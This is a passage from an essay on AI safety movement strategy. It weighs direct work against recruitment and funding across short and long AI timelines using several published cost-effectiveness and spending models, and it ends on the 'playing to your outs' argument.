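where ln is the natural logarithm. Take *x* as 100 person-years and *y* as a million. There are four tenfold ranges between them, so each one holds 25 percentage points of probability. Going from 1,000 person-years to 2,000 adds about 7.5 points to the chance of success. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 also adds 7.5, although it costs ten times as much. This is what people mean by logarithmic returns: each doubling of the total is worth the same.

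The value of one more person-year is the slope of that curve:

marginal chance = 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*))

Once *x* and *y* are chosen, the logarithm in this formula is fixed, so the marginal chance is proportional to 1/*z*. Here *z* is all the work people will have done by the time they need the answer, not just the work done so far. In the example, an extra person-year adds about 0.001 percentage points when the total is 10,000 and about 0.0001 points when it is 100,000. A person-year in 2026 therefore adds more to the chance in a scenario where the total will reach 10,000 than in one where it will reach 100,000, even though today's total is the same in both.

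The 1/*z* result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distribution. Cotton-Barratt also starts from complete ignorance of the problem's scale and updates on the work people have already done without success. This gives a Pareto distribution instead, which has a long tail of very hard cases. An extra unit of work after *z* still has a chance of success proportional to 1/*z*.

In a later piece, he moved from single problems to whole research fields and to lobbying for a range of related policy changes, both of which are closer to what a movement does. But ignorance doesn't guarantee logarithmic returns. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the usual way of scoring causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness holds for any pattern of returns. Returns are logarithmic only if importance and tractability stay constant as total effort grows.

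### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt's report compares AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015, so by 2035, with AI that arrives between 2035 and 2085. He left out later arrivals because he thought present work would matter less in those cases. He chose 20 years as a rough guess at where people would need different strategies, and invited readers to draw the line elsewhere.

The first model counts only the direct value of work and assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. For each scenario, the value of an extra unit of work is the chance of the scenario, times the relevance of present work to it, divided by the total effort it will receive. Relevance allows for the fact that people who work long before a problem arrives will get some things wrong. Dividing one scenario's value by the other's gives

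value(early) / value(later) = (probability of early / probability of later) × (relevance to early / relevance to later) × (total effort in later / total effort in early)

The effort ratio has the later scenario on top because an extra unit is worth less where the total is larger.

The second model makes nearly the opposite assumption, that effort breeds effort. Suppose the work on each scenario grows exponentially by its own momentum, because researchers attract other researchers. If an organiser raises the total work done so far by 1%, the total will still be 1% higher than it would have been when the deadline comes. Under logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whether the deadline is 2030 or 2070. What matters is how large a percentage one unit of work adds today, which is bigger where people have done less. So

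value(early) / value(later) = (probability of early / probability of later) × (past effort on later / past effort on early)

Cotton-Barratt needed numbers for these ratios and asked researchers at his institute.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, later ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
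| Past effort, later ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at the early scenario would be worth about three times as much as one aimed at the later scenario, even though the early scenario is less than a quarter as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario would be worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one.

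All of these guesses came from people at one institute. Eight people guessed the probabilities after a discussion, and only five guessed each of the other ratios, without a discussion. The direct-work model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for each ratio and 153 with the highest. The growth model gives anything from 0.17 to 17. These extremes may combine different people's guesses, but Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's numbers to another's might be enough to reverse a definite conclusion.

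He meant the two models to err in different directions, and he thought the truth lay somewhere between them. His firmest conclusion was that neither scenario beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also concluded that work on the later scenario is valuable mostly because it attracts more people and attention, and that it should be designed with that in mind. With less confidence, he thought the field should give early scenarios more attention than it then did.

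That advice looks better now than it did in 2015. The median guess of 0.22 implies an 18% chance that AI would arrive by 2035, assuming it arrived within 70 years. Ord, one of the more cautious of today's well-known forecasters, has a median of 2038. If current forecasts are roughly right, the researchers gave the early scenario too little probability, and the case for prioritizing it is stronger than under either model.

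### The same models with today's odds

Ord gives AI a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years, which makes the early scenario a quarter as likely as all later ones combined. He hadn't moved his median when he spoke to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2026, though he couldn't rule out AI arriving within nine months. Greenblatt gives even odds for the same five years, which makes the early and later scenarios equally likely. In April 2026 he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, nearly double his earlier estimate. That is consistent with even odds over five years, though he called his guesses unstable. The next table changes only the probabilities and keeps Cotton-Barratt's other medians.

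| Source of the odds | Probability ratio | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute researchers, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Greenblatt | 1 | 15 | 3 |

With Ord's odds, the two models still give different answers about which scenario deserves the extra effort. With Greenblatt's, early scenarios deserve it in both. But Ord's and Greenblatt's odds are for a five-year cutoff between early and late scenarios, while the researchers guessed the other ratios for a 20-year cutoff. The 15 and the 3 in the last row combine ratios for different cutoffs, so a funder shouldn't treat them as estimates.

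The effort ratio of 10 still holds up fairly well after the change, because it matches the growth table above, in which a field that grows 20% a year does about ten times as much work over fifteen years as over five. With Ord's odds and the same relevance ratio of 1.5, the direct-work model favours the early scenario whenever the later one will receive more than about 2.7 times as much effort. Even a field that never grew would slightly exceed that threshold. It is hard to say whether the relevance ratio should rise or fall. Work for the next five years is easier to aim than work for the next twenty, but the new "later" period begins in 2031 and is also easier to foresee than the old one.

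I trust the past-effort ratio of 3 least. In 2015, people who thought about AI safety mostly had distant dates in mind, and they guessed that they had done more work on the later scenario. The field has grown greatly since then, and Ord says there are now many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. If people have by now done twice as much work on early scenarios as on later ones, the ratio is 0.5, and the growth model gives 0.5 on Greenblatt's odds and about 0.13 on Ord's. Both results would favor movement-building for the later scenario. The case for early scenarios is therefore much stronger for direct work than for recruitment that mainly produces more recruitment.

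Ord's ratio of 0.25 also counts every later date, including those more than 70 years away, which Cotton-Barratt left out. Ord puts about a 10% chance on arrival more than a century away. Leaving that out raises his ratio only slightly, to about 0.29.

### What could weaken the case

Extra work may not help in a very early scenario. In Cotton-Barratt's model, work has no chance of success until the total reaches *x*, the lowest plausible difficulty. If nobody could solve the problem with fewer than 20,000 person-years, and people will have done only 10,000 by the deadline, one more person-year adds nothing, however neglected the scenario is. His example is a project with a known, repetitive part that will take 1,000 units whatever happens, plus a part of unknown difficulty. International agreements may be similar, since governments have to negotiate, ratify and build inspection bodies in sequence,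 and there is a limit to how much more staff can shorten each stage.

For problems that might be impossible, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the value of the work by the chance that it can succeed at all. If extra work could certainly help in the later scenario, Ord's ratio of 3.75 falls below 1 when the chance that extra work can help in the early scenario is under about 27%. For Greenblatt's 15, the threshold is about 7%. These thresholds depend on the same uncertain inputs as the ratios, but they show how pessimistic a critic must be to favor the later scenario. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, anyone who claims that one cause is 100 times less tractable than another must think that the other is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that no feasible plan exists for the first. A critic who wants to write off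 early scenarios altogether therefore needs more than general pessimism about 2028 and has to explain why no plan for them could work.

Taylor and MacAskill take a middle position, that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately have the most leverage towards the shorter end of that range. Donors have more towards the longer end, because starting projects and training people takes time, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. Movement-builders are closer to the donors' position, because they spend money and mentors' time on people who are mostly not ready yet.

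Returns may also not be logarithmic, and Cotton-Barratt warned in his appendix that his results depended quite a bit on this assumption. If the chance of success instead rises with the square root of total effort, ten times as much effort makes each extra unit about three times less valuable, compared with ten times less valuable under logarithmic returns. The direct-work result with the 2015 medians then drops from 3.3 to about 1, a tie between early and later scenarios. With no diminishing returns, it drops to 0.33, which strongly favors later scenarios. If returns diminished faster than logarithmically, the case for early scenarios would be stronger than Cotton-Barratt found.

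The assumption fits research on a problem that nobody understands better than it fits much of movement-building. Organisers who have trained 300 people have a fair idea what training the next 100 will cost, so their uncertainty about the difficulty of that step doesn't span a factor of a thousand. Diminishing returns appear later, when those people compete for the same mentors and research ideas. In a campaign for a particular law, the value of extra work may even rise until the campaign has nearly enough votes. In an early scenario, a little more help is worth a great deal if the campaign would otherwise fall just short, and almost nothing if it would never come close.

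Finally, the early scenario becomes less neglected as more people come to expect AI soon. The direct-work ratio compares total effort in the two scenarios, so an influx of newcomers preparing for 2030 reduces the advantage of joining them. If early effort doubled while later effort stayed the same, the effort ratio would fall from 10 to 5 and the 2015 result from 3.3 to about 1.7. The recent jump in applications to SPAR suggests that such an influx may have begun. But if the newcomers stay in the field for decades, they also add to effort in the later scenario, and the ratio may hardly change.

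It could also fall because the later scenario gets less effort than a growth curve implies. Ord fears that if AI safety advocates warn loudly about 2028 and nothing happens, people will dismiss their ideas as discredited. Funders might leave and recruits take other jobs, so the field could be small again by 2035. One of the five researchers in 2015 thought the later scenario would receive only 1.4 times as much effort as the early one. With that figure and the other medians, the direct-work model gives 0.46, which makes effort on the later scenario worth about twice as much as effort on the early one.

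## When does growing the movement first beat acting now?

If AI timelines are long, early movement-building has time to grow. People who join AI safety this year may recruit others next year, money that funders hold back can earn interest, and an early decision about which problems matter can steer everyone who joins later. Growing the movement first beats acting now if this growth is worth more than what the same people and money could achieve immediately. That depends on how fast the growth is and whether it lasts until advanced AI arrives.

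### Growth first, research later

Toby Ord made this case in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where he asked when people should do each kind of work against threats to humanity's survival. He began with a reason to wait. The further off a threat is, the less people can tell about what form it will take or how to tackle it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was greater, that regulation mattered more than engineering, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Their work would then have lost much of its value, even though they had made no mistake.

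Other kinds of work are worth more the sooner people do them. One is what Ord called course-setting, which means checking whether the movement is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not. A movement training specialists for the wrong risk wastes less if it notices in the second year than in the tenth. Another is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organisation better, as long as the gain lasts and needs little upkeep. The third is growth, where Ord thought an extra hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later.

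He was least sure about what he called serial depth. Some research has to be done in stages, like building a skyscraper floor by floor, and extra staff can't speed it up much. That is a reason to start early, but the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that movement-building and course-setting should come first, then gathering flexible resources such as money and political influence, and specialist research last. He thought it quite plausible that narrow research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

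The hundred-hour figure is demanding because the growth set off by one hour of movement-building would have to continue at 20% a year for 25 years, or 14% a year for 35. Ord based that range on a survey in which experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers gave even odds by 2050. He also expected movements to level off once the people who were easiest to interest had joined.

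He also recommended growth "over the next decade", which ended in 2024. His median is now 2038, twelve years away. By his essay's reasoning, direct work should get a larger share now than in 2014. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, since researchers can study AI systems that resemble the ones they worry about.

Ord allowed for some early research if it helped set the course or attract people. One reader went further, arguing that a movement needs something to build around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do it while talking about research attracts people who like to talk. If so, a fellowship that produces good papers also recruits people, and it matters less whether research or movement-building comes first.

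### Three, ten and twenty years

Suppose an organiser spends a year on recruitment and recruits one person who would otherwise never have joined. The recruit needs two years to become useful, about what a capable student needs after a first course. She then works full-time, and she and the people she brings in form a group that grows at a constant rate. The table shows the person-years of work this group has done by the time AI arrives, which is the growth multiplier of the organiser's year, and the growth of the whole field over the same period.

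| AI arrives after | Field grows 10% a year: size | Work from one recruit | Field grows 25% a year: size | Work from one recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3 times | 1 person-year | 2 times | 1 person-year |
| 10 years | 2.6 times | 11 | 9.3 times | 20 |
| 20 years | 6.7 times | 46 | 87 times | 218 |

If the organiser could have spent the year on direct work instead, winning one additional recruit only breaks even when AI is three years off, whatever the field's growth rate. When AI is ten years off, she breaks even with one additional recruit for every 11 years she spends recruiting, or every 20 years if the field grows at 25%. The ten-year bars are low, and even the three-year bar may be within reach. The 2022 course taught by BlueDot's founders cost about £7,500 for each person it seems to have brought in from outside the field, not counting further training. But a newcomer's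 first year is rarely worth as much as an experienced researcher's. If a researcher's year is worth four of a newcomer's, she needs four additional recruits to justify a year away from her research when AI is three years off.

The large numbers in the last row need more caution because they depend on the assumption that people already in the field bring in everyone who joins. If half of all newcomers join because of the news instead, an extra recruit brings in people at only half the rate. In a field growing at 25% a year, the group made up of her and the people who join because of her grows at 12.5% and does about 59 person-years of work over the twenty years, instead of 218.

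In a field that grows at 25% a year, the extra person-years are also worth less, because everyone else's total rises almost as steeply as the group's. Under logarithmic returns, the group adds nearly the same amount to the chance of success after ten years as after twenty, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model. But a person-year of direct work done today makes up a share of the total after twenty years that is only a tenth of its share after ten. This difference is the main reason recruitment beats direct work in long scenarios.

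### Letting the money wait

Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford, made a similar argument for money, which he called patient philanthropy. A donor who cares as much about people in a hundred years as about people today can invest the money and give away a larger sum when people know more about what works. In the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell argued that the benefits of waiting outweigh the risks, which include losing the money and changes in society's values. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he considered several donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the more patient donors spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard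 (2025) objects that the recipients can invest too. If poor families put a cash gift into an index fund that earns 7% a year, a donor gains nothing by holding the money in the same fund for them.

The objection has more force for movement-building, because a grant that trains researchers is already an investment. The funder has to compare the return on a fund with the return on training people. Nobody has a good estimate of how the cost of reducing AI risk will change. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* leaves the question open for lack of a simple model of the future cost of reducing existential risk.

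### Dividing people between work and recruitment

Money and people also affect each other, since a movement can pay for recruitment and can ask its members to earn money for it. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) models both together. Its movement has money, which earns a steady return, and members, some of whom leave or die each year. The movement divides its members between direct work, recruitment and earning money to donate, and its spending between direct work and recruitment. Direct work and recruitment each take both money and members' time, with diminishing returns. The movement tries to do as much good as possible over all future time, but discounts later good at a rate δ, which covers both impatience and the yearly risk that a catastrophe, a confiscation or a change in values ends the whole project.

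If δ is low enough, the movement stops growing at a certain size, and the shares of its members who recruit and who do direct work stabilize. Spending on recruitment and spending on direct work both keep rising, but at different rates, so one eventually takes nearly all the money. Recruitment does if members are so scarce that the best use of money is to recruit more of them, which Sempere and Trammell compare to a Ponzi scheme. Otherwise, direct work does. The outcome depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly people leave the movement.

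The answer changes easily, as the earlier drafts show. Sempere (2020) found in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* that almost every case ended in the Ponzi-like state. Even in that state, recruiters made up only about 0.5% of members in his simulation, which started with 100,000 members and $10 billion and lost 5% of members a year. In his March 2021 draft, either ending was possible. He noted there that Trammell strongly suspected a movement will shrink if it doesn't recruit, which would favour direct work in the long run.

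Both endings lie far in the future, so they offer movement-builders little guidance for the next ten years. The 2021 draft also contains a more practical rule, though Sempere offered the reasoning behind it as a hypothesis. A movement should recruit until the return on further recruitment falls to the return on its investments. If recruitment returns 10% a year at first and investments return 6%, the movement should keep spending on recruitment until the last dollar returns just over 6%. The amount it needs to spend to reach that point doesn't depend on how rich it is. A poor movement that cannot borrow should therefore put nearly everything into recruitment at first, while a rich one can afford to recruit and do direct work at the same time. AI safety was much closer to the poor movement's position in 2014 than it is today.

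Sempere and Trammell's movement counts as patient only if

δ < *r* − *γη*

where *r* is the return on money, *γ* the yearly growth in what a worker can produce, and *η* a measure of how fast the returns to direct work diminish. With the sample values from the 2020 draft, the right-hand side is 6% − 3% × 1.1 = 2.7%. Ord's one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years comes to about 4.5% a year. If everything the movement is saving for must happen before AI arrives, that 4.5% belongs in δ, and the movement isn't patient by this test. Greenblatt's even odds come to about 14% a year. The model also leaves out the possibility that work done soon will reduce δ, which is what AI safety work is for.

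### Spending against an unknown date

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model around the arrival of AI itself. They imagined one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, and asked how much of it the funder should spend each year to give AGI the best chance of going well. The funder has three stocks. Money is the first. Research is the second, and includes skilled researchers as well as their findings. Influence is the third, meaning control over how AI develops, whether through laws or through personal contacts. Each year the stocks change as follows:

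change in money = interest − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × *c* − 0.25 × influence

The small exponents on spending mean steep diminishing returns. If the funder doubles research spending for a year, research grows only 23% faster. The factor influence^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for those who already have some, because of their reputation. The factor *c* falls as more people compete for the attention of AI developers. It starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 by 2022, and eventually reaches 0.02, when influence costs fifty times what it did at the start.

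The last term in each of the lower two equations is decay. Influence loses a quarter of its value a year, which gives it a half-life of 2.8 years. Cook guessed this figure, and his range for the half-life runs from about three months to four and a half years. He said he thought about each input for at least five minutes, and sometimes only that long. Research decays much more slowly, with a half-life of about 23 years.

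The funder's preparedness combines research and influence, each of which can only partly replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work adds almost nothing at the bottom, a lot in the middle, and little at the top. To score a spending plan, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance of success in that year, reduce each product slightly for the risk of other disasters, and add up the results.

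The table gives the average share of capital that the best plan spends each year from 2022 to 2030, at three levels of difficulty. Each level is defined by the chance of success if AGI had arrived straight away.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

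Funders were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should spend more whatever their AI timelines. Moving the median timeline from 2030 to 2050 cuts the best spending rate by nearly half if the safety problem is easy and to a seventh if it is hard. A funder who faces a hard problem with plenty of time does better to save until there is enough money to reach the point where extra spending helps most, but a 2030 median rarely leaves time for that.

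How much the spending schedule matters also depends on AI timelines. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by about 38% in relative terms for an easy problem with a median timeline of 2030, but by only 1.6% for a hard problem with a median of 2050.

The two researchers also looked for cases in which a funder should bet against their own forecast. A funder who expects AGI around 2030 should sometimes save money for worlds where it arrives later, but only if the chance of success is very low now (0.1% in their example) and could rise steeply within a few decades. The risk of other disasters must also be small, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little. They thought this combination unusual. Conversely, a funder whose median forecast is 2050 should still spend heavily now if research can't replace influence, and influence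 either fades quickly or is about to become expensive. They wanted more people to study this second case because the chance to act on it will soon be gone.

Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges and tested simple plans against random draws. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterward. He ran few samples and called the results preliminary. They are still a better guide than the 35% for a funder who isn't sure how hard the problem is, because the 35% depends on knowing the difficulty and on a median of 2030.

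Cook and Corlouer's second model, in an appendix, is closer to the choice movement-builders face. In it, the movement has a single stock of people, skills, trust and the like, which it can spend on direct work. That work loses about 40% of its value each year. Cook and Corlouer assumed the stock grows by 40% a year at first, a rate the field has matched since then, and by 20% later. With a median timeline of 2040 or 2050, the best plan spends no more than about 3% of the stock a year on direct work in the early years. With a median of 2030, it spends 5% to 10%.

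This strongly supports growing the movement first, but partly because of the shape of the forecast. Their probability curves start from zero and give very little weight to AGI in the first few years. They warned that a forecast giving those years substantial weight would call for more direct work from the start. Kokotajlo's forecast does give them substantial weight.

### Why a simpler model spends less

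Michael Dickens had earlier reached much lower figures in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough. If they have bought enough by the time it arrives, humanity survives and they can spend any remaining money on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies.

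If the median AI timeline is 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade, the highest rate in the three cases.

Most of the gap between the two models' spending rates comes from how they value money left over after AGI. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave that money no value, and the best share to spend each decade was much larger, sometimes everything. Cook and Corlouer also give it no value, so their funder saves only to spend on safety later. They also assume that influence fades, so a funder has to keep spending to maintain it, whereas research in Dickens's model stays useful permanently. Finally, their funder's money grows by 20% a year at first, which makes early spending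 easier to replace. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell.

Which assumption fits depends on the funder. Someone whose only aim is AI safety has little use for money once the outcome is settled, so Cook and Corlouer's version is closer. A foundation that also pays for malaria nets does, if money can still buy anything useful by then, which Dickens doubts. Neither set of numbers justifies choosing a 5% spending rate over 8%. But in all of these models shorter timelines call for faster spending, and that result is much more trustworthy than any particular rate.

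When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens modelled a movement with 1% of the people it needed, a 20% yearly return on recruitment and a median AGI date of 2050. The best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. At 20% a year, a movement grows a hundredfold in about 25 years, so research would start at about the time the movement reached the size it needed. In half of all cases, though, AGI would arrive before anyone had done any research. This is presumably still the best plan because a movement that small would fail in those cases anyway. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled people correctly.

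### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's assumptions about money and dates don't match the movement today. They based their starting sum of $4 billion on an estimate that the wealth behind effective altruism was $32.3 billion and an assumption that roughly 15% of it would go to AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that wealth, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of their report. Without his share, 15% of the remaining wealth is about $2.3 billion. Halving the starting money in their model cuts the chance of success by about 31%.

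The outlook for money has since improved. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimates that fortunes from OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to about $37 billion of giving a year across all causes, if their owners aim to give away 10% annually. She warns that either company could stumble as FTX did. Existing funders are also spending faster. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, Cari Tuna says that she and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, are approaching the rate at which they will spend it down, so the old figure of 3% a year is out of date.

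In 2022, the most urgent case in the study was a 2030 median, then eight years away. That median is now four years away, and Cook and Corlouer never modeled one so close. Ord's median is twelve years away, between the eight and eighteen years of their 2030 and 2040 cases. For a problem of medium difficulty, that would put the best rate somewhere between 12% and 30% a year, if nothing else had changed.

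There is also a newer argument for saving. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that investors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. They make a case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, and for not treating AGI as a deadline. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), MacAskill's draft has a large donor give away only about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a funding platform, thinks 30% to 50% is better, because future donors already own AI shares and their giving will grow faster than anyone's investments. *We need unhobbled donors* also urges individual donors to give early, arguing that the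 new money will arrive slowly and unevenly.

The disagreement is mostly about money. Donors can save money until 2030, but they can't hire experienced people on the day they decide to spend it unless someone has already trained them. If much more money arrives, whether next year or during an intelligence explosion, the movement will need trained people to decide how to use it, unless AI can do that well by then. Such training takes a couple of years, so it is one of the few kinds of growth that both camps should want to fund now.

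### What stops the growth

Calculations that assume a constant growth rate eventually break down because people leave. A movement of 1,000 people that loses 5% a year needs 50 recruits to stay the same size, and one of 20,000 needs 1,000. Sempere and Trammell assumed that recruitment gets harder so quickly that, even with more money, newcomers end up only replacing those who leave. In the discussion under their post, Sempere showed that a movement can grow forever if money and recruiters' time keep reinforcing each other. He thought evidence should decide between the two assumptions, but nobody has collected it.

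Clumsy outreach can also shrink the pool of potential recruits. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) tracks whether each person has heard of the movement and how favourably they view it. Publicity that makes a million people aware of AI safety but puts most of them off could leave the pool smaller.

AI safety will probably run short of mentors before it runs short of interested people, judging by the jump in SPAR's applications. If one person in ten can supervise newcomers, and each takes on two a year, the field can't grow by more than 20% a year, even if nobody leaves. Fast growth makes the shortage worse. In a field that grows by 25% a year, nearly half the people joined within the last three years, compared with a quarter in a field that grows by 10%. Cook and Corlouer point out that newcomers also have more to learn as research piles up, and that funders don't have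 enough people to judge proposals.

Ord warned in 2014 that rapid growth might alter a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse, and that organisers should weigh this against the benefit of growing sooner. Donors can drift away as well as members. Sempere and Trammell assumed that money never leaves the movement, but commenters on their post worked out that any such losses directly reduce the return on investment, which makes it more likely that the movement should be impatient.

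A collapse can undo years of growth at once. FTX's failure wiped out more than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer had counted. Recovery would take about four years at that wealth's earlier growth rate of 21% a year, and about eight years at 10%. Even a modest annual risk of collapse makes a large difference over long periods. If a movement grows by 10% a year but has a 5% chance each year of collapsing completely, its expected size after twenty years is 2.4 times its present size, compared with 6.7 times if there were no risk of collapse.

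Finally, a movement may keep all its gains but no longer have a use for many of them. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1% to 30% of today's research on language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. At their decay rates, about three-quarters of a stock of research would remain after ten years without upkeep, but only 8% of a stock of influence would. An organiser who expects AI in 2040 therefore gains little by introducing students to an American company's current safety staff. Teaching them general skills would be better because, as Levin pointed out, such skills hold their value better over long periods.

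## When is it sound to plan only for the worlds you can still win?

Funders who save because AI may arrive late, or hurry because it may arrive soon, usually give the other possibility some weight. Some people in AI safety ignore one possibility altogether. They think the outcome is already settled if AI arrives on certain dates, so they work only on the cases where they could still succeed. They call this "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games.

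### What a losing card player does

In Magic: The Gathering, each player draws cards from their own deck and tries to reduce the other's life total to zero. An out is a card or event that a losing player needs in order to win. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy column from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, describes a professional match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew a card that deals damage. He could have used it to kill Ruel's best creature, but he would still have lost a few turns later. He aimed it at Ruel instead, which could only work if he then drew something to deal the last 3 points of damage, and he did.

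The columnist also works through a simpler case, in which a player will lose unless she draws End Hostilities, a card that destroys all creatures.

| | She doesn't draw it | She draws it |
|---|---|---|
| She plays normally | Loses | Probably loses |
| She plays as if it is coming | Loses | Probably wins |

Playing as if the card is coming can't hurt her chances, however unlikely the card is, because she loses every game in which it doesn't come. This depends on End Hostilities being the only card that can save her. If several cards could, she has to consider how likely each one is and how to keep as many of those chances open as possible. A player who is ahead should instead guard against the cards that could still beat her.

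### How the phrase reached AI safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic of the well-known writers on AI, attacked similar reasoning in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue between two fictional characters. Coral, a security expert, explains why a project to build merchant drones has almost no chance of making them secure. Amber suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, because otherwise Amber can't win. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness".

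Yudkowsky published his "Death With Dignity" post on April Fools' Day 2022, though he had said much the same on other days. He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so small that it would still round to 0% if doubled. To keep people motivated, he suggested that they try to improve the odds anyway and count each doubling of the odds as one more point of "dignity".

In the post, an imagined reader asks whether he should act as if his clever scheme will work, since everyone dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky says no. He expects that if people survive, it will be because something turned out easier than anyone predicted and somebody who saw the situation clearly was ready to take advantage of it. Someone who has assumed the difficulties away won't be ready. He also warns that people rarely stop at one comfortable assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason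 that they are doomed if it is true, so they assume it isn't.

Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky's post within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He thought the two phrases described the same strategy but objected to the mood of Yudkowsky's. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, while "playing to your outs" describes a good Magic player who knows she will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win.

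He also told readers not to bet on an unlikely scheme just because they had one. He said that people who know of no out should look for one, for example by finding extremely talented people who could do good research. By that account, some movement-building counts as looking for outs.

### One slogan, opposite plans

Delaney describes how this reasoning can favour planning for long timelines. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely, especially if AI comes soon, will conclude that if humanity survives, AI probably came late. She may then decide to prepare only for late arrival.

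*New cause area* applies the idea over several decades. The post argues for human intelligence amplification, finding ways, including genetic ones, to produce people intelligent enough to solve problems that defeat today's researchers. Its writer accepts that slowing AI down comes first, but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out!" The writer argues that a way out in 40 years would be much better than one in 50, even if AI will probably arrive within 15.

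Other people use the same reasoning to justify working only on early arrival. A safety researcher at a leading AI company may have influence there today, but by 2040 a different company or a government could be in the lead, and nobody there would know her. She could conclude that she has influence only if AI comes soon. Cook and Corlouer's spending model also produced bets on both early and late arrival, depending on the inputs.

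The answer can also depend on how well someone thinks things are going. If early arrival is the more dangerous case, a pessimist looking for worlds she can still win will find most of them late, while an optimist guarding against worlds she could still lose will find most of them early. Delaney lists both arguments. Overall, he finds the reasons for working on shorter timelines a bit stronger and suggests aiming at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is about 2033 on Ord's forecast and 2028 on the one Kokotajlo published early in 2026. He calls this very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all the possible dates.

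### What effort changes

To choose between an early and a later world, a planner still has to multiply the probability of each, P, by her leverage there, Δ, which is the number of percentage points by which her effort raises the chance of success. The chance of success itself doesn't come into the calculation.

Suppose an early world is 60% likely, and a year of someone's effort would add 0.1 points to the chance of success there. A later world is 40% likely, and the same year would add 0.5 points. In expectation, a year aimed at the early world adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 points, and a year aimed at the later one adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The year is therefore better spent on the later world, even though that world is less likely. The table shows how the answer changes with different inputs.

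| What changes | Early world | Later world |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Early arrival is 85% likely | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| The effort adds 0.4 points in the early world | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The effort adds only 0.1 points in the later world | 0.06 | 0.04 |
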